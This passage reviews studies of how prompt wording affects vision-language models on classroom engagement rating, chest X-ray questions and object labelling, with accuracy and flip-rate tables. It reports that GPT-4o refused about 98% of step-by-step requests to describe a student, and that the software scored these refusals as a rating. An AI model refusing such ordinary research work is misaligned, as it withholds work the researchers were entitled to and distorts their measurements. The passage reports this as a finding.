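*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested CLIP and four models that answer in text on the same images. The models rated engagement from 0 to 3, either for one student in a webcam frame (300 images) or for a whole classroom (1,168 images). Each model had three prompts. The minimal prompt only named the levels, the rubric described typical behaviour at each level, and the step-by-step prompt asked for a description before the rating. CLIP can't follow instructions, so its third set of class texts described moods and postures instead.

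| Model | Student: minimal | Student: rubric | Student: step by step | Classroom: minimal | Classroom: rubric | Classroom: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.0% | 31.3% | 35.0% | 14.4% | 24.7% | 67.3% |
| BLIP-VQA | 25.3% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 39.1% | 67.9% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.3% | 15.7% | 39.0% | 7.4% | 49.2% | 33.9% |
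| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.0% | 30.0% | 35.3% | 50.5% | 64.9% | 33.6% |

Neither type of classifier was consistently less sensitive to wording. CLIP had the widest range on classrooms (53 points) but one of the narrowest on individual students (6 points).

The prompts aren't equivalent, however. Goyal and colleagues derived the classroom labels from behaviours such as raising a hand or using a phone. The rubric mentions these behaviours, so it includes information about how the labels were made that the minimal prompt lacks. GPT-4o gained 29 points from this information, while CLIP gained 10 and still did worse than guessing. GPT-4o's gain shows that it can use a definition, not that it is sensitive to rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

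Several of the scores come from giving every image the same rating. Always answering level 2 would be correct for 35.3% of the students and 33.6% of the classrooms. BLIP-VQA put every classroom in level 2 with all three prompts, so its flip rate was zero, but its answers contained no information about the images. CLIP's predictions for individual students also used only one or two levels. Its similarity scores for the four class texts all fell within a range of about 0.07, so one text could easily become a hub.

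GPT-4o's 36.0% on individual students has another cause. It refused about 98% of the step-by-step requests because they asked it to describe a real person, and the software recorded each refusal as level 2. This made the step-by-step prompt look like GPT-4o's best on that dataset. If the software had counted refusals as errors, as Mesabah and colleagues do with unreadable answers, accuracy would have been about 2% at most. *PSF-Med* instead excludes such answers from its flip rates, which removed 3.2% to 8.7% of each model's responses. Results can therefore differ between studies because they score the same kind of answer differently.

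Chat models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. Goyal and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times with one prompt, and its rating changed for 32% of the images. On average, two runs disagreed on 21% of the images. CLIP gives the same prediction every time. To measure the effect of wording in a chat model, a researcher needs to repeat the original prompt and compare how often the answer changes between repeats with how often it changes after a paraphrase.

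### Tests on newer models

In August 2026, saillab, which created *PSF-Med*, tested several newer models on rephrased yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. It used the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets, so the results don't represent typical questions.

| Model | Share of paraphrases that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 8.4% |
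| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answers more often than the smaller GPT-5-mini when the prompt was reworded, and Claude Opus 5 was no more consistent when it reasoned before answering. Some of these answers may have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated.

Low flip rates can be misleading here too. On one of the datasets, MedGemma-1.5-4B had a flip rate of only 0.8%, but it answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. In an earlier test in *PSF-Med*, the larger MedGemma-27B flipped less often than MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But some of the larger model's consistency probably came from ignoring the picture, because it gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66% for the smaller model.

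Defining the labels in the prompt still helps at least one recent model. *CueClash* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 600 judgements about how objects are arranged in three dimensions. Accuracy was 85.7% with the basic prompt, 88.0% with verbal definitions of the labels and 89.0% with numerical ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference (86.5%).

Step-by-step prompts did more harm in *Vision-Language Model Reasoning for Contextual Semantic Mapping in Intralogistics* (2026), where the models labelled objects in a warehouse setting. Compared with a direct request, they lowered the labelling score by 9.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6.25% for GPT-5.1. The instruction therefore still matters for some newer models, but none of these tests repeats the ten-prompt experiment on them, so it is unknown whether rewording a many-class instruction would move their accuracy by 25 points,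 as it did for GPT-4o.
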